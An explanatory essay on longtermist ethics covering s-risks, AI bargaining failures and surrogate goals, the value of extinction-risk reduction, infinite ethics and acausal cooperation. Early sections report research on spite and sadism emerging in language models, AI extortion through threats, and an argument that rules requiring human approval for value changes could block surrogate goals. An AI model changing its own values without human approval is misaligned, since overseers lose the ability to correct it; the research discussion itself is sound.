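AI systems themselves might become cruel. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies how traits such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness emerge in language models, and whether they carry over to situations unlike those in training. According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the charity recently narrowed this research from personality traits in general to malevolent ones.

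Even AI systems with no cruel aims could cause great suffering through conflict. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the charity published in April 2026, describes two AIs that each commit a successor to demanding 60 percent of some resource. If neither can check the other's commitment in time, both may lock in incompatible demands. Althaus and Gloor add that a side without compassion can extort concessions from a compassionate one by threatening to create suffering.

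DiGiovanni looks for agreements that make failed negotiations less harmful without favouring either side. One is to give an AI a surrogate goal, so that it cares slightly more about something harmless, such as a pile of worthless metal, than about what it really protects. An extortionist will then threaten the metal, and carrying out the threat hurts nobody. Another agreement is for both sides to accept the outcome of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Tomasik's warning applies to this one, because a detailed simulation might contain minds that suffer.

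These agreements are hard to set up. An AI that expects conflict to do less damage may demand more, as an insured driver may take more risks, and the other side may then refuse to take part. Well-meant safety rules could also prevent such agreements. If developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war then kills the humans, the AI can never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use such agreements by default, and works on making it more likely that they will still be able to.

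### Does reducing extinction risk do more good than harm?

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue that our descendants will probably have values we would endorse on reflection, and the technology to act on them. They give three more reasons to want humanity to survive, which apply even to people who put suffering first. Humans might relieve suffering that already exists in nature or on other planets. If we die out, less compassionate aliens might settle our part of the universe. Work to prevent extinction also tends to promote international cooperation and prevent smaller catastrophes.

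DiGiovanni disputes both the ethics and the forecasts. The optimistic case rests mainly on the claim that people pursue good outcomes far more often than bad ones, which may well be true. But many longtermists think a good future needs a complicated mixture of things, such as freedom, knowledge, love and variety. If so, a future can easily lack most of that value, while suffering needs no such mixture to be bad. The argument is weaker for someone who thinks only happiness is valuable, since happiness could be nearly as simple as pain.

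Humans could end the suffering of wild animals on Earth, but they could also spread wildlife to other planets or simulate it. DiGiovanni's calculation uses a one-in-a-million chance that they do so on the scale of a million Earths. In expectation, that adds as much suffering as wild animals on one Earth endure, which cancels the benefit of ending it here. Someone who ignores one-in-a-million chances in arguments for longtermism should ignore this one too.

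Suppose human settlement of space would be bad because of the suffering it caused, and aliens would replace us with probability *p* if we died out. Our survival then reduces suffering only if alien settlement would be more than 1/*p* times as bad as ours. Brauner and Grosse-Holz put *p* at 30 percent, so alien settlement would have to be more than 3.3 times as bad. Aliens would also arrive later and reach fewer galaxies, which makes that threshold harder to reach.

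Tomasik adds that humans may not control how space is settled from Earth. In one of his examples, settlement guided by human values causes half as much suffering as settlement by aliens, but there is a 50 percent chance that a rogue AI or some other force takes over and causes as much as the aliens would. Human survival then leads to 75 percent as much expected suffering as alien settlement, so it reduces expected suffering only if the chance that aliens would settle space in our place is above 75 percent. Overall, he gives about a 70 percent chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevented, leaving happiness aside.

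A good reply to the arithmetic about aliens is that the aliens we might pre-empt could be unusually callous, because civilisations that want to spread life regardless of its quality would probably settle more of space than cautious ones. But if such aliens exist, human settlers might fight them, which could cause more suffering than leaving space to them.

Another argument for survival is that it preserves option value. If our descendants learn that spreading into space would be terrible, they can decide not to go, whereas extinction is permanent. Tomasik doubts that they would make the right choice, because most people like the idea of more life. DiGiovanni adds that space settlement would be hard to stop once it had begun.

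The estimates on both sides are fragile. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that future beings will spend 40 times as much on other-regarding aims we would endorse as on opposite aims, and conclude that humans would relieve more suffering in space than they created. DiGiovanni thinks the ratio should be at most 10, which reverses the conclusion. No evidence yet distinguishes a ratio of 40 from one of 10. A later critique, *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, adds little weight because its authors had committed to the critical side before they began and had little background in the subject.

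DiGiovanni concludes only that the case for survival is not robust and that longtermists have better options, such as reducing s-risks. A participant in an online debate recorded in *Discussion Thread* took a similar but more optimistic position, calling the value of a surviving civilisation positive "but not robustly so". The exchange gives someone who assigns equal weight to happiness and suffering little reason to stop preventing extinction, but some reason to check what else a project changes.

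### Why they don't oppose survival

The main writers on s-risks deny that people who expect the future to be bad must hope for extinction, or even hasten it. DiGiovanni argues against any attempt to increase extinction risk because it would discredit the cause of reducing suffering, could cause other catastrophes that leave survivors in a worse world, and would violate moral principles that we should take seriously even if we are unsure of them.

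Tomasik's reasons for cooperation are largely strategic. Some people will continue to develop AI and space technology, and stopping all of them would take extreme measures. Supporters of space settlement might agree not to create suffering simulations if their opponents helped them, or at least stopped opposing them. If opposition had a 1 percent chance of preventing all the suffering and cooperation had a 20 percent chance of preventing half of it, cooperation would prevent ten times as much in expectation. Cooperation also protects against being wrong about settlement, which Tomasik gives a 30 percent chance of reducing suffering.

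Tomasik compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by exploiting the other in any one round but both do better if they cooperate throughout. When the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments of this game, the most successful strategies were never the first to stop cooperating.

This reasoning doesn't undermine most work against extinction, but it changes which projects look best. Althaus and Gloor favour efforts to make the world more stable, which could improve both humanity's chances of survival and the future that follows. They are more doubtful about disaster shelters, because the survivors might rebuild with worse values and fiercer arms races. Some AI safety work reduces both extinction risk and s-risks, but a project can also reduce the first while increasing the second. Partly for this reason, *Ethical analysis of purported risks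 and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) considers these risks together.

The cooperative attitude depends on people being both careful and well-intentioned. In a comment on Bentham's Bulldog's essay about the crazy train, titotal worried that someone might try to end humanity because of a mistake in their calculations. When guessing 10 instead of 40 can reverse a conclusion, there is good reason never to treat such an estimate as permission to cause harm.

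### People who don't take this step

Some longtermists don't take this step because they expect good futures to be overwhelmingly more likely than bad ones. Others weigh happiness and suffering equally, so they will keep working to prevent extinction unless they think bad futures are nearly as likely and large as good ones, or that work on s-risks is much more effective.

Many people find the scenarios too speculative. Baumann replies that an s-risk could occur in many ways, so the total probability can be substantial even if each one is unlikely. Ten independent possibilities with a 0.5 percent chance each would give about a 5 percent chance that at least one happened. That calculation is correct, but describing more scenarios does not by itself make an s-risk more likely. The probabilities are guesses, and the possibilities may not be independent, since several require conscious software.

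Baumann also replies that the argument doesn't depend on the largest numbers. In a note to the 2017 introduction, Baumann doubts that the far future is many orders of magnitude more important than the present. This view weakens the objections to relying on tiny probabilities of vast outcomes. But it also gives less reason to put the far future ahead of present suffering, so ending factory farming might be the better use of the money.

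Some reasons to preserve humanity don't depend on adding up welfare. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* discusses theorists who think humanity's existence is valuable both in itself and for the happiness of future people. They can want to prevent extinction even if future suffering and happiness exactly balance, though a terrible enough future might outweigh the value of humanity's existence.

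Some people who take s-risks seriously decide they can do more good elsewhere. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), one participant suggested that preventing extinction attracts a broader coalition, so it is easier to make progress on, although fewer people work on improving the values that shape the future. Mia Taylor, the Center on Long-Term Risk's interim research director, left for Forethought, another research organisation, in August 2025. According to the center's *Summer Update 2025* (2025), Taylor expected to do more good on other longtermist priorities but intended to keep contributing to s-risk work.

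## What happens to these comparisons if the universe is infinite?

Weighing future happiness against future suffering assumes that each adds up to a definite total, which may not be true in an infinite universe. The next step in the argument adds the premise that the world may already contain infinite value, or that something we do has a non-zero chance of producing it.

Ordinary cosmology gives reasons to think that infinitely many people may well exist, though this is not settled. Askell's doctoral thesis in philosophy, *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (2018), reviews the evidence. In standard models, flat space goes on forever unless it wraps round on itself like the screen in some video games, and satellite data strongly suggest that the part we can observe is flat. Inflation, the theory that the very early universe expanded exponentially, also supports the idea. In typical versions,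 the expansion never stops everywhere and keeps producing new "pocket universes", infinitely many of which could support life.

It is much less likely that we can do anything for infinitely many of them. Nothing travels faster than light, and life as we know it will probably end when the universe runs down, so our influence seems to be finite. The exceptions are speculative. Our descendants might learn to create new universes or build computers that perform infinitely many operations. Some religions promise eternal afterlives, and on some theories of choice, our decisions matter through what they reveal about distant copies of us. But few people can honestly give all of these a probability of exactly zero.

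### Adding to an infinite total

Suppose infinitely many people each have a welfare of 1. Curing a disease in ten of them adds 10 units, but the total is infinite before and after. Killing a million people doesn't change it either. Anyone who ranks actions by the total value of the resulting world must call both actions equally good. Bostrom named this "infinitarian paralysis" in a 2011 paper and thought that any theory that couldn't escape it had to be rejected.

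Even a larger benefit, such as raising everyone from 1 to 2, leaves the total infinite. If there are infinitely many bad lives as well as good ones, there may be no total. For example, with infinitely many people at +2 and infinitely many at −1, the sum grows without limit if we count one of each in turn, but falls without limit if we count three unhappy people for every happy one, even though both methods eventually count everybody.

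Carlsmith finds paralysis less worrying than Bostrom does. A utilitarian can ask how much welfare an action adds rather than what the world's total is, and the cure adds 10. Bostrom objects that consequentialists wanted to make the world better, but this approach tells them to do things that leave its value unchanged. Carlsmith is content to help people, which seems a good enough answer for ordinary choices but gives no way to choose between actions that might have infinite effects.

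### Pascal's Wager

The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that if heaven is infinitely good, any chance that God exists is reason enough to live as a believer. The same reasoning defeats strong longtermism. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety is worth 10<sup>19</sup> lives. But a 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of creating infinitely many happy lives is worth infinitely many lives in expectation, so it outweighs the AI spending just as the AI spending outweighed malaria nets.

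Unlike fanatics about finite value, someone who is fanatical about infinite value need not care how small a probability is. Carlsmith imagines a choice between two buttons in a world where everyone is miserable. The blue button is certain to create a utopia lasting trillions of years, while the red button has a tiny chance of creating a utopia that never ends. The infinite fanatic presses red, and would still press it if the chance turned out to be vastly smaller than they had thought and the button would also kill a trillion children.

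Expected value doesn't even settle which infinite payoff to pursue. A certainty of heaven and a one in a trillion chance of it both have infinite expected value, though the certainty is obviously better. Adding any chance of an infinite hell leaves infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. We could go back to finite considerations if the chances of infinite good and infinite harm cancelled, but Bostrom argued that this would be nearly a miracle, because our hunches about them would have to balance perfectly.

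Two of the rules for refusing the mugger also work here. The first treats small enough probabilities as zero, which removes most of these payoffs. The second puts a ceiling on value, which limits how much an endless utopia can be worth. This ceiling has to apply to the value of each improvement. If it applied to the total value of history, and the universe already contained infinite good and little harm, the total would already be at the ceiling and nothing we did would matter.

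Carlsmith doesn't think this is the hardest part of the subject, because someone willing to accept finite fanaticism can accept the infinite kind on similar grounds. The remaining problem is how to compare infinite outcomes with one another, which arises even without risk.

### Better for some, worse for nobody, and no better overall

The Pareto principle holds that one world is better than another if it is better for some people and worse for nobody. Anonymity holds that it doesn't matter who has which life, so two worlds with equally many people at each level of welfare are equally good. The two principles never conflict in finite worlds, but they do in infinite ones, as Carlsmith shows with an example adapted from earlier work. In the example, the same people exist in both worlds, and the patterns continue forever.

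| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| World B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

World B is better for persons 3, 7, 11 and so on, and worse for nobody, so by Pareto it is better. But we can also match the first person who has a good life in A to the first who has one in B, the second to the second, and so on, and do the same for the people at 0. This leaves nobody unmatched in either world, so the two worlds have equally many people at each level, and by anonymity they are equally good.

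Carlsmith would give up anonymity. If infinitely many people are suffering and someone adds infinitely many more who suffer just as much, the same pairing works, so anonymity implies that nothing has become worse. But rejecting anonymity is uncomfortable too. Suppose there is one person for every whole number, positive and negative, and each person's welfare equals their number. If everyone gains 1, Pareto implies that the world has improved. Yet each person has moved up to the level their neighbour used to have, so nobody could tell the new world from the old one without knowing who was who.

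Applying Pareto to people can also conflict with applying it to times. In James Cain's example, an endless line of immortal people starts out happy, and each day the next person in line becomes sad forever. On any day, finitely many people are sad and infinitely many are happy, but each person has finitely many happy days followed by infinitely many sad ones. This world is better at every time, but worse for every person, than the reverse case, in which everyone starts out sad and one person a day becomes happy forever. Carlsmith chooses the reverse case because people seem to matter more fundamentally than times.

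### What Bostrom, Askell and Wilkinson would give up

In a 2011 paper, Bostrom suggested measuring worlds with hyperreal numbers, which include infinities of different sizes. A hyperreal can be written as an endless list of ordinary numbers, in this case the running total of welfare as we count through the world. If everyone has a welfare of 1, the list is 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. Raising the first person to 2 changes it to 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on, which is larger at every position, so helping one person improves an infinite world.

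Often, though, neither list is larger at every position. If people's welfare runs 1, −2, 1 and then repeats, the running total goes 1, −1, 0 forever. Whether this world is better than nothing, worse than nothing or neutral depends on which infinite set of positions we treat as the decisive majority. The mathematics allows any of the three, and according to Carlsmith the choice "corresponds to nothing of plausible ethical relevance".

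Bostrom also discussed a cruder rule, which is to maximise the chance of an infinitely good outcome minus the chance of an infinitely bad one, and to use finite values only to break ties. Carlsmith tests a similar rule that gives a value of zero to any world with both infinite pleasure and infinite pain. Under this rule, one barely conscious, slightly happy lizard that lives forever is as good as infinitely many people in endless bliss. If each of those people once gets a speck of dust in the eye, their world contains infinite pain and its value drops to zero. It would then be worth giving up that world for a minuscule chance of the lizard, even if the likely result were infinitely many people who are tortured forever but get one lick of a lollipop each, because the licks add up to infinite pleasure and bring that world's value to zero too.

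Askell keeps Pareto for people and gives up the assumption that any two worlds can be ranked. Her thesis contrasts Balmy, an endless chain of islands where three in four people are happy, with Blustery, where only one in four is. Balmy looks better. But suppose different people live in the two worlds, and consider an argument of the kind she uses, which needs two more worlds:

1. Assume that Balmy is at least as good as Blustery. This can't depend on who lives where, so it must hold for any other pair with the same patterns.
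2. Build a second Balmy out of Blustery's people. Both worlds have infinitely many happy people, so we can fill its happy places using only people who were happy in Blustery, and still leave some of them out. Blustery is then better for some people than the second Balmy, and worse for nobody.
3. Build a second Blustery out of Balmy's people, in which everyone who was happy in Balmy is happy, and some others are too. By Pareto, it is better than Balmy.
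4. So Balmy is at least as good as Blustery, which is better than the second Balmy, which is at least as good as the second Blustery, which is better than Balmy. Balmy would have to be better than itself.

The assumption must be false, and the same reasoning rules out Blustery being at least as good as Balmy. Askell concludes that most infinite worlds are incomparable, and admits that this creates serious puzzles about which actions are permissible. It also clashes with common sense. Marginal Revolution's *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (2018), a blog post about the thesis, uses the example of giving someone chocolate ice cream. This seems to make them better off, and we should be able to judge that without worrying much about the rest of the cosmos. Pareto supports that judgement only if nobody loses.

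A third approach takes into account where people are located. Draw a region around any point, let it grow evenly in all directions, and compare the totals inside. If one world's total eventually exceeds the other's by at least some fixed amount and continues to do so, that world is better. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed this in 1997, and Frank Arntzenius extended it to risky choices by using the expected value at each position. The approach gives the natural verdict that Balmy is better than Blustery, because a region with 4 million people contains 3 million happy ones in Balmy and 1 million in Blustery, and the gap grows with the region. Wilkinson (2021) argues for an approach of this kind that treats positions in space and time, not people, as the places where value occurs.

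The approach violates Pareto for people, because Balmy and Blustery can have the same inhabitants, arranged so that some are better off in Blustery and nobody is worse off. It also makes distance matter in itself. If an endless line of happy planets that never interact were moved 1 percent closer together, no one would benefit, but a region that held 100,000 of them would now hold about 101,000. The approach therefore counts the closer arrangement as better, even if the move also creates 900 planets as miserable as the others are happy. With a large enough region, the same is true for any finite number of miserable planets.

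Comparing regions also requires matching positions in one possible world with positions in another. Wilkinson answers that any worlds we have to choose between share a past, so we can identify a future position by its distance from past events, such as the signing of Magna Carta. Carlsmith doubts that this covers every case, since a newly created universe might have no such relation to ours.

### Why this isn't only a utilitarian problem

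Carlsmith thinks these results end some utilitarians' hope of keeping their theory simple. They accept whatever it implies, however repellent, because they always get more expected happiness in return. But in infinite cases the theory often gives no verdict. To get one, they must add claims about persons, order or distance, which make the theory as complicated as the ones they hoped to replace.

But everyone needs to be able to say that endless bliss with a speck of dust is better than endless torture with a lollipop. In *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, Hong and Russell (2024) show another conflict, between a version of Pareto, on which what is better for everyone is better overall, and the principle that an option is better if it is sure to turn out better. This conflict affects many moral theories besides utilitarianism and many theories of risk besides expected value.

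A coin game shows how the two can differ. An infinite population is split into groups of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and someone flips a coin until it lands heads.

| First heads on flip | Chance | Gain 10 each | Lose 4 each | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | Group of 1 | Group of 3 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | Group of 3 | Group of 9 | −6 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | Group of 9 | Group of 27 | −18 |

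A person in the group of 3 has a 1 in 4 chance of gaining 10 and a 1 in 2 chance of losing 4, so they gain 0.5 on average. The average is also positive for everyone in every other group, so playing the game is a good prospect for each person. But however the coin lands, the losses are larger than the gains.

### Does longtermism survive?

Many real choices escape these problems if they change things for only finitely many people. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, point out that almost every proposal in the field lets us compare two outcomes by adding up the differences between them, person by person, whenever the sum doesn't depend on the order. Suppose everyone after person 5 also has a welfare of 1 in both of these outcomes:

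| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second outcome | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Both totals are infinite, but the differences add up to 1, so the first outcome is better. For risky choices, Tarsney and Wilkinson compare each person's chances of reaching each level of welfare, and leave out everyone whose chances stay the same. Greaves and MacAskill's calculation for AI safety then works as before, however many people live in distant galaxies.

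This method can even handle some infinite effects. In some cosmological models, random fluctuations keep producing conscious brains forever after the universe has run down. Our actions may affect which brains appear, but we have no idea how, so the probability we assign to any particular brain is the same whichever option we choose.

Infinite effects that we can predict are harder to compare. If humanity survives, our descendants might create new universes, so reducing extinction risk slightly raises the chance that infinitely many more people will exist. If all of them would have good lives, raising that chance from 50 to 51 percent is better than any finite benefit. This strengthens the case for longtermism, since such technology lies far in the future. But if the new universes would contain infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones, the differences have no definite sum and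 the method gives no answer. It also gives no answer if we can influence an infinite society's values and must choose between a society where welfare alternates between 2 and 6 and a more equal one where it alternates between 3 and 4.

These hard cases arise in the decisions that longtermists care about most. Preventing extinction predictably affects whether anyone ever creates a universe, while choosing breakfast probably doesn't. Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that if the right theory can compare such prospects, the case for longtermism almost certainly still holds and is probably stronger. If it usually can't, they think we would have good reason to abandon the additive, impartial view on which the main case for longtermism rests. That view's axioms already face a difficulty, since one impossibility result they review shows that no explicitly definable ranking of all infinite worlds can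 satisfy even weak forms of Pareto and anonymity.

They are still inclined to keep the additive view because the alternatives look worse to them. One alternative is to count later welfare for less. Suppose each place in a sequence counts half as much as the one before, and a single happy person occupies the second place, for a value of 0.5. Carlsmith calculates that, on this view, moving that person to the first place would justify creating infinitely many suffering people from the fourth place onwards, since the total would still rise to 0.75.

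Ignoring sufficiently small probabilities is more promising. It could exclude the created universes and leave the finite calculation intact. But longtermists who do this have to set the threshold low enough that it doesn't also exclude the improbable outcomes their own arguments rely on.

### People who stop here

Some people refuse to extend their ethics to infinite cases. Scott Alexander, who also would not follow his own principles of population ethics into extreme cases, would "just refuse to extend things to infinity". This is defensible, because a person can be sure that helping someone is good without having a theory of infinite worlds, just as people could count long before anyone had a theory of numbers.

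Others consider only what they can causally affect. This restriction avoids paralysis if their influence is finite, and Tarsney and Wilkinson's method shows that it needn't be arbitrary. But there is still a small chance that their influence is infinite, so they also need a reason to ignore that chance.

A different response is to deny that infinities are real. One commenter on *On infinite ethics*, the essay that became Carlsmith's thesis chapter, saw no reason to think that the standard axioms of set theory describe the world, and so no reason to care about the moral puzzles they generate. A subtler version treats infinity only as the limit of finite cases. We might suppose that the universe has a small chance of ending each day, calculate expected welfare, and let that chance shrink towards zero. This gives definite answers, but whether the world is good still depends on the order of events.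 If daily welfare repeats the cycle 2, −1, −1, the result approaches 1. It approaches 0 if the order is −1, 2, −1, and −1 if the order is −1, −1, 2.

Carlsmith also objects that infinite space is a live scientific hypothesis. Rejecting it because it makes ethics difficult would be a "striking bit of armchair physics", a phrase he borrows from Russell. Someone who did so would have to keep insisting that the universe was finite no matter what astronomers found.

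Carlsmith would leave most of the question to later generations. He favours helping humanity become a wiser and more capable civilisation, which would understand infinite ethics better and know whether infinite effects were possible. This outlook is sometimes called "wisdom longtermism". Bostrom, Beckstead and Thomas have made similar suggestions. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Askell called the problem important but not urgent, and didn't think people should spend all their time on it.

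Carlsmith can't prove that this plan is better than converting people to whichever religion promises the largest heaven without a theory of infinite value, but he thinks the plan holds up better given how little we know. It recommends much the same work as ordinary longtermism, including preventing extinction, but gives less weight to size. A one in 10 million chance of settling a billion galaxies is worth 100 galaxies in expectation, so a longtermist who adds up happy lives should prefer it to settling one galaxy for certain. Someone who mainly wants a civilisation wise enough to work out what to do about infinity would probably choose the one galaxy.

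## Can a choice matter to beings it cannot physically affect?

Most of an infinite universe lies beyond our reach, and the next step is to claim that our choices can still make a difference to those living there, though they seem not to. This claim rests on the added premise that we can have a reason to act because of what our choice reveals about choices made elsewhere, or because the same reasoning produces both, even if neither choice affects the other.

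### Newcomb's problem

The premise comes from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time sets out two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. Yesterday she put $1 million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. You can now take the opaque box or both.

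According to evidential decision theory, you should choose the act that would be the best news. Someone who takes one box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Someone who takes both can expect the $1,000 plus a 1 percent chance of the million, or $11,000. Taking one box is better news as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

Under causal decision theory, you should choose the act that would cause the best outcome, which here means taking both boxes. The million is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and your choice can't change that. Either way, taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 richer than taking only the opaque one. A friend who could see into the opaque box and wanted you to be rich would tell you to take both, whatever was inside.

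Evidentialists ask why people who take both boxes end up poorer if taking both is rational. Causal theorists have a good answer, which is that the predictor gives better options to people who will take one box, so their larger winnings don't show that they chose better. Similarly, if a predictor paid a million dollars to everyone who believed that the moon was made of cheese, the belief would still be false. A causal theorist can also agree that it would have been wise to become a one-boxer last week, because that would have caused the predictor to fill the box.

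Causal theorists can also point to cases where following a correlation looks foolish. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, discusses one that Yudkowsky devised. A gene makes people likely to chew gum and also to die of throat abscesses, but the gum itself lowers the death rate from 99 to 89 percent among carriers and from 11 to 8 percent among everyone else. Chewing gum is evidence that you carry the gene, because most chewers do, but refusing it would only make you more likely to die. Evidentialists reply that the gene probably works through a craving. Once you notice the craving, you already have that evidence, and chewing adds none. This reply is convincing only if people can tell what is driving their decisions.

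Philosophers remain divided. In a 2009 survey, 31 percent favoured taking both boxes, 21 percent favoured taking one, and the rest gave some other answer.

### Two identical agents

Carlsmith finds the case of the AI system and its exact copy more persuasive. Each must either take $1,000 or send the other $1 million. The table shows what the first system receives.

| | Copy sends | Copy takes |
|---|---|---|
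| System sends | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| System takes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever the copy does, taking pays $1,000 more than sending, so causal decision theory recommends taking. Carlsmith objects that two of these four results are impossible, because the system and its copy always make the same choice. Suppose the system is initially 99 percent sure that its copy will take. Under causal decision theory, the expected value of sending is then $10,000, and that of taking is $11,000. But the system knows that it would receive $1 million if it sent, so it could never reasonably expect only $10,000 from sending.

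The causal theorist can accept all this and still recommend taking. Both systems would be better off if both sent, but neither can make that happen, because each controls only its own choice. Sending would be welcome evidence that the copy also sends, but it would not cause the copy to send.

Each side finds the other's advice absurd. Carlsmith calls taking the $1,000 "totally crazy", while the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls the opposite advice "insane". That advice comes from functional decision theory, developed by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which holds that an agent should choose as if deciding what every copy of its decision procedure will do.

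Carlsmith's argument about exact copies is stronger than the causal one, which relies on outcomes that can't occur. But people don't meet exact copies of themselves, and the case for sending the money weakens as the two agents become less alike.

### How much correlation is enough?

Suppose two agents are merely similar. Let *p* be the probability that the other agent cooperates if you do, and *q* the probability that it cooperates if you don't. If cooperating costs you *c* and the other agent's cooperation is worth *b* to you, an evidentialist should cooperate when

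*b*(*p* − *q*) > *c*, or equivalently *p* − *q* > *c*/*b*.

When both agents are equally likely to cooperate overall, *p* − *q* is the ordinary correlation between their choices. With Carlsmith's payoffs, this correlation only has to exceed one-tenth of 1 percent for sending to be worth more than taking. If each agent could send $3,000 instead of $1 million, it would have to exceed one-third. For example, if the other agent sends 60 percent of the time when you do and 20 percent of the time when you don't, sending is worth $1,800 and taking is worth $1,600. If the 60 percent falls to 50, sending is worth only $1,500.

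Adding more agents lowers the correlation required. Oesterheld adapts a game by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter in which 20 people who think alike each choose privately whether to gain $5 or give $2 to each of the other 19. If everyone gives, each receives $38, and if nobody does, each receives $5. On the evidential view, giving pays if it raises the probability that each other player gives by more than about 13 percentage points. With 1,000 players, a quarter of a point would be enough. Hofstadter used the term "superrationality" for cooperating because people who think alike are likely to choose alike.

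### From correlated choices to acausal trade

Four assumptions turn this game into a proposal about the real universe:

1. The universe is so large that it contains many agents who reason about such problems much as we do.
2. Our choices are therefore evidence about theirs.
3. Some of these agents have different values from ours, and care about what happens in places they can't reach, including here.
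4. Each can sometimes do a lot for others' values at little cost to its own.

The fourth assumption is plausible because effort usually has diminishing returns. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering, in a world where little suffering remains. This person could either reduce it by 1 more unit or create 100 units of value for agents elsewhere who also care about happiness, art and science. A lover of art may live in another world, with plenty of art and much misery that would be easy to relieve. Both agents' values are better served if each also promotes the other's. This is acausal trade in a broad sense. In the narrower sense, each side predicts or simulates the other and helps only if the other would help in return.

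To see what the argument depends on, suppose two billion agents reason somewhat as you do. Half, including you, want less suffering, and the other half want more art. Each agent can produce either 1 unit of what it values or 3 units of what the other half values. The table shows how much your values gain or lose if you cooperate.

| How much your cooperating raises others' chance of doing so | Gain from art lovers | Loss from agents who share your values | Net effect |
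|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for everyone | 30 million | 10 million | +20 million |
| 1 point for art lovers, 10 points for agents who share your values | 30 million | 100 million | −70 million |

The loss arises because agents who share your values also stop serving them directly. The single unit you give up yourself hardly matters. It matters more whether your choice is nearly as strong evidence about agents with different values as it is about those who share yours.

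Oesterheld compares the gain from a billion weakly correlated agents to drawing balls from a large box. If each draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, a million independent draws will almost certainly include many blue balls. So the gain isn't a long shot like paying Bostrom's mugger, but only if the chances are largely independent. If they all depend on one doubtful claim, such as the truth of evidential decision theory, there might be no benefit.

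*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) shows that the gains also depend on how common the other values seem. In one of the model's examples, the benefit from resources grows with their square root. If each side thinks half of all agents hold the other side's values, then under the best bargain each gives away half its resources and gains about 41 percent. If each side thinks only a tenth do, each gives away about 1 percent and gains less than 1 percent. The gains shrink more slowly if returns diminish faster. If everyone has the same values, there is nothing to trade.

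### What it would change

Oesterheld's proposal is now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL. In its simplest version, you give other cooperators' values the same weight as your own, so you promote their values whenever you can do so more efficiently than your own. You do this even for agents who could never help you, because your choice is evidence about whether others who can help you will. You cannot exempt yourself, because agents who reason as you do would then exempt themselves too.

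We can help only agents who care about our part of the universe. An alien who wants only its own comfort gains nothing from what we do here. We also need some idea of what these agents value. Oesterheld thinks biological and cultural evolution provide at least weak evidence about this, because they may favour some values on many planets.

Oesterheld's practical advice is fairly tame, and includes promoting ordinary cooperation, moral reflection and respect for a range of values. Campaigning for one's own values against rival values becomes less attractive, because it suggests that agents elsewhere are campaigning for theirs. People focused on preventing astronomical suffering and people focused on creating a flourishing future would each give more weight to the other's goal. Perhaps the most important recommendation is to ensure that superintelligent AI reasons well about decision theory,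 since it could learn far more than we can about whom to help and how. But Treutlein warns that promoting ECL could worsen other risks from advanced AI.

Even willing cooperators may fail to settle on the same bargain. Treutlein proves that they must all maximise the same weighted sum of their values to get the full benefit, but they can't meet to choose the weights. A natural choice is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains compared with no deal. But without negotiation, it isn't clear what "no deal" means, and some groups might do better by cooperating only among themselves.

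### The Evidentialist's Wager

Someone who thinks causal decision theory is probably right may still have reason to act on evidential decision theory. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues) replaces the money in Newcomb's problem with medicine. Box A holds one dose that will save a life, and box B holds ten doses or none. If the predictor is 99 percent reliable, taking only box B is better by 8.8 expected lives under evidential decision theory, while taking both boxes is better by 1 under causal decision theory.

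If you have only a 1 percent credence in evidential decision theory, its credence-weighted advantage is 0.088 lives, against 0.99 for causal decision theory, so taking both boxes is still better. But if other altruists face similar choices, taking one box is evidence that they will save more lives too. This raises the stakes on the evidential view but not on the causal one. Taking one box becomes the better choice once the evidential stakes have grown by a factor of 11.25. If your choice makes each of the others just 1 percentage point more likely to take one box, 1,025 of them are enough. MacAskill and colleagues consider this a conservative requirement, given how many people could live in the future.

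The wager assumes that we should hedge between decision theories. To support this, MacAskill and colleagues imagine a book from the future that settles beyond doubt which theory is correct. When lives are at stake, paying $5 to read it before deciding seems sensible. Yet each theory, taken alone, implies that you should keep the $5 and make the choice it recommends.

The main difficulty is that we would also be uncertain how to hedge. We would then need a theory for handling that uncertainty, another for uncertainty about that theory, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress "a major challenge" and assume that it has a solution. Someone who instead follows whichever theory they find most probable can ignore the wager.

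Others may object that the comparison unfairly favours the evidential view. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the two theories differ in the probabilities they use, not in the value they give a life, so we can measure both on one scale. They add that correlations can also reduce the evidential stakes. If your evil twin makes the same choices as you but uses the proceeds to undo half of your good work, the evidential stakes are half as large as they would be without him.

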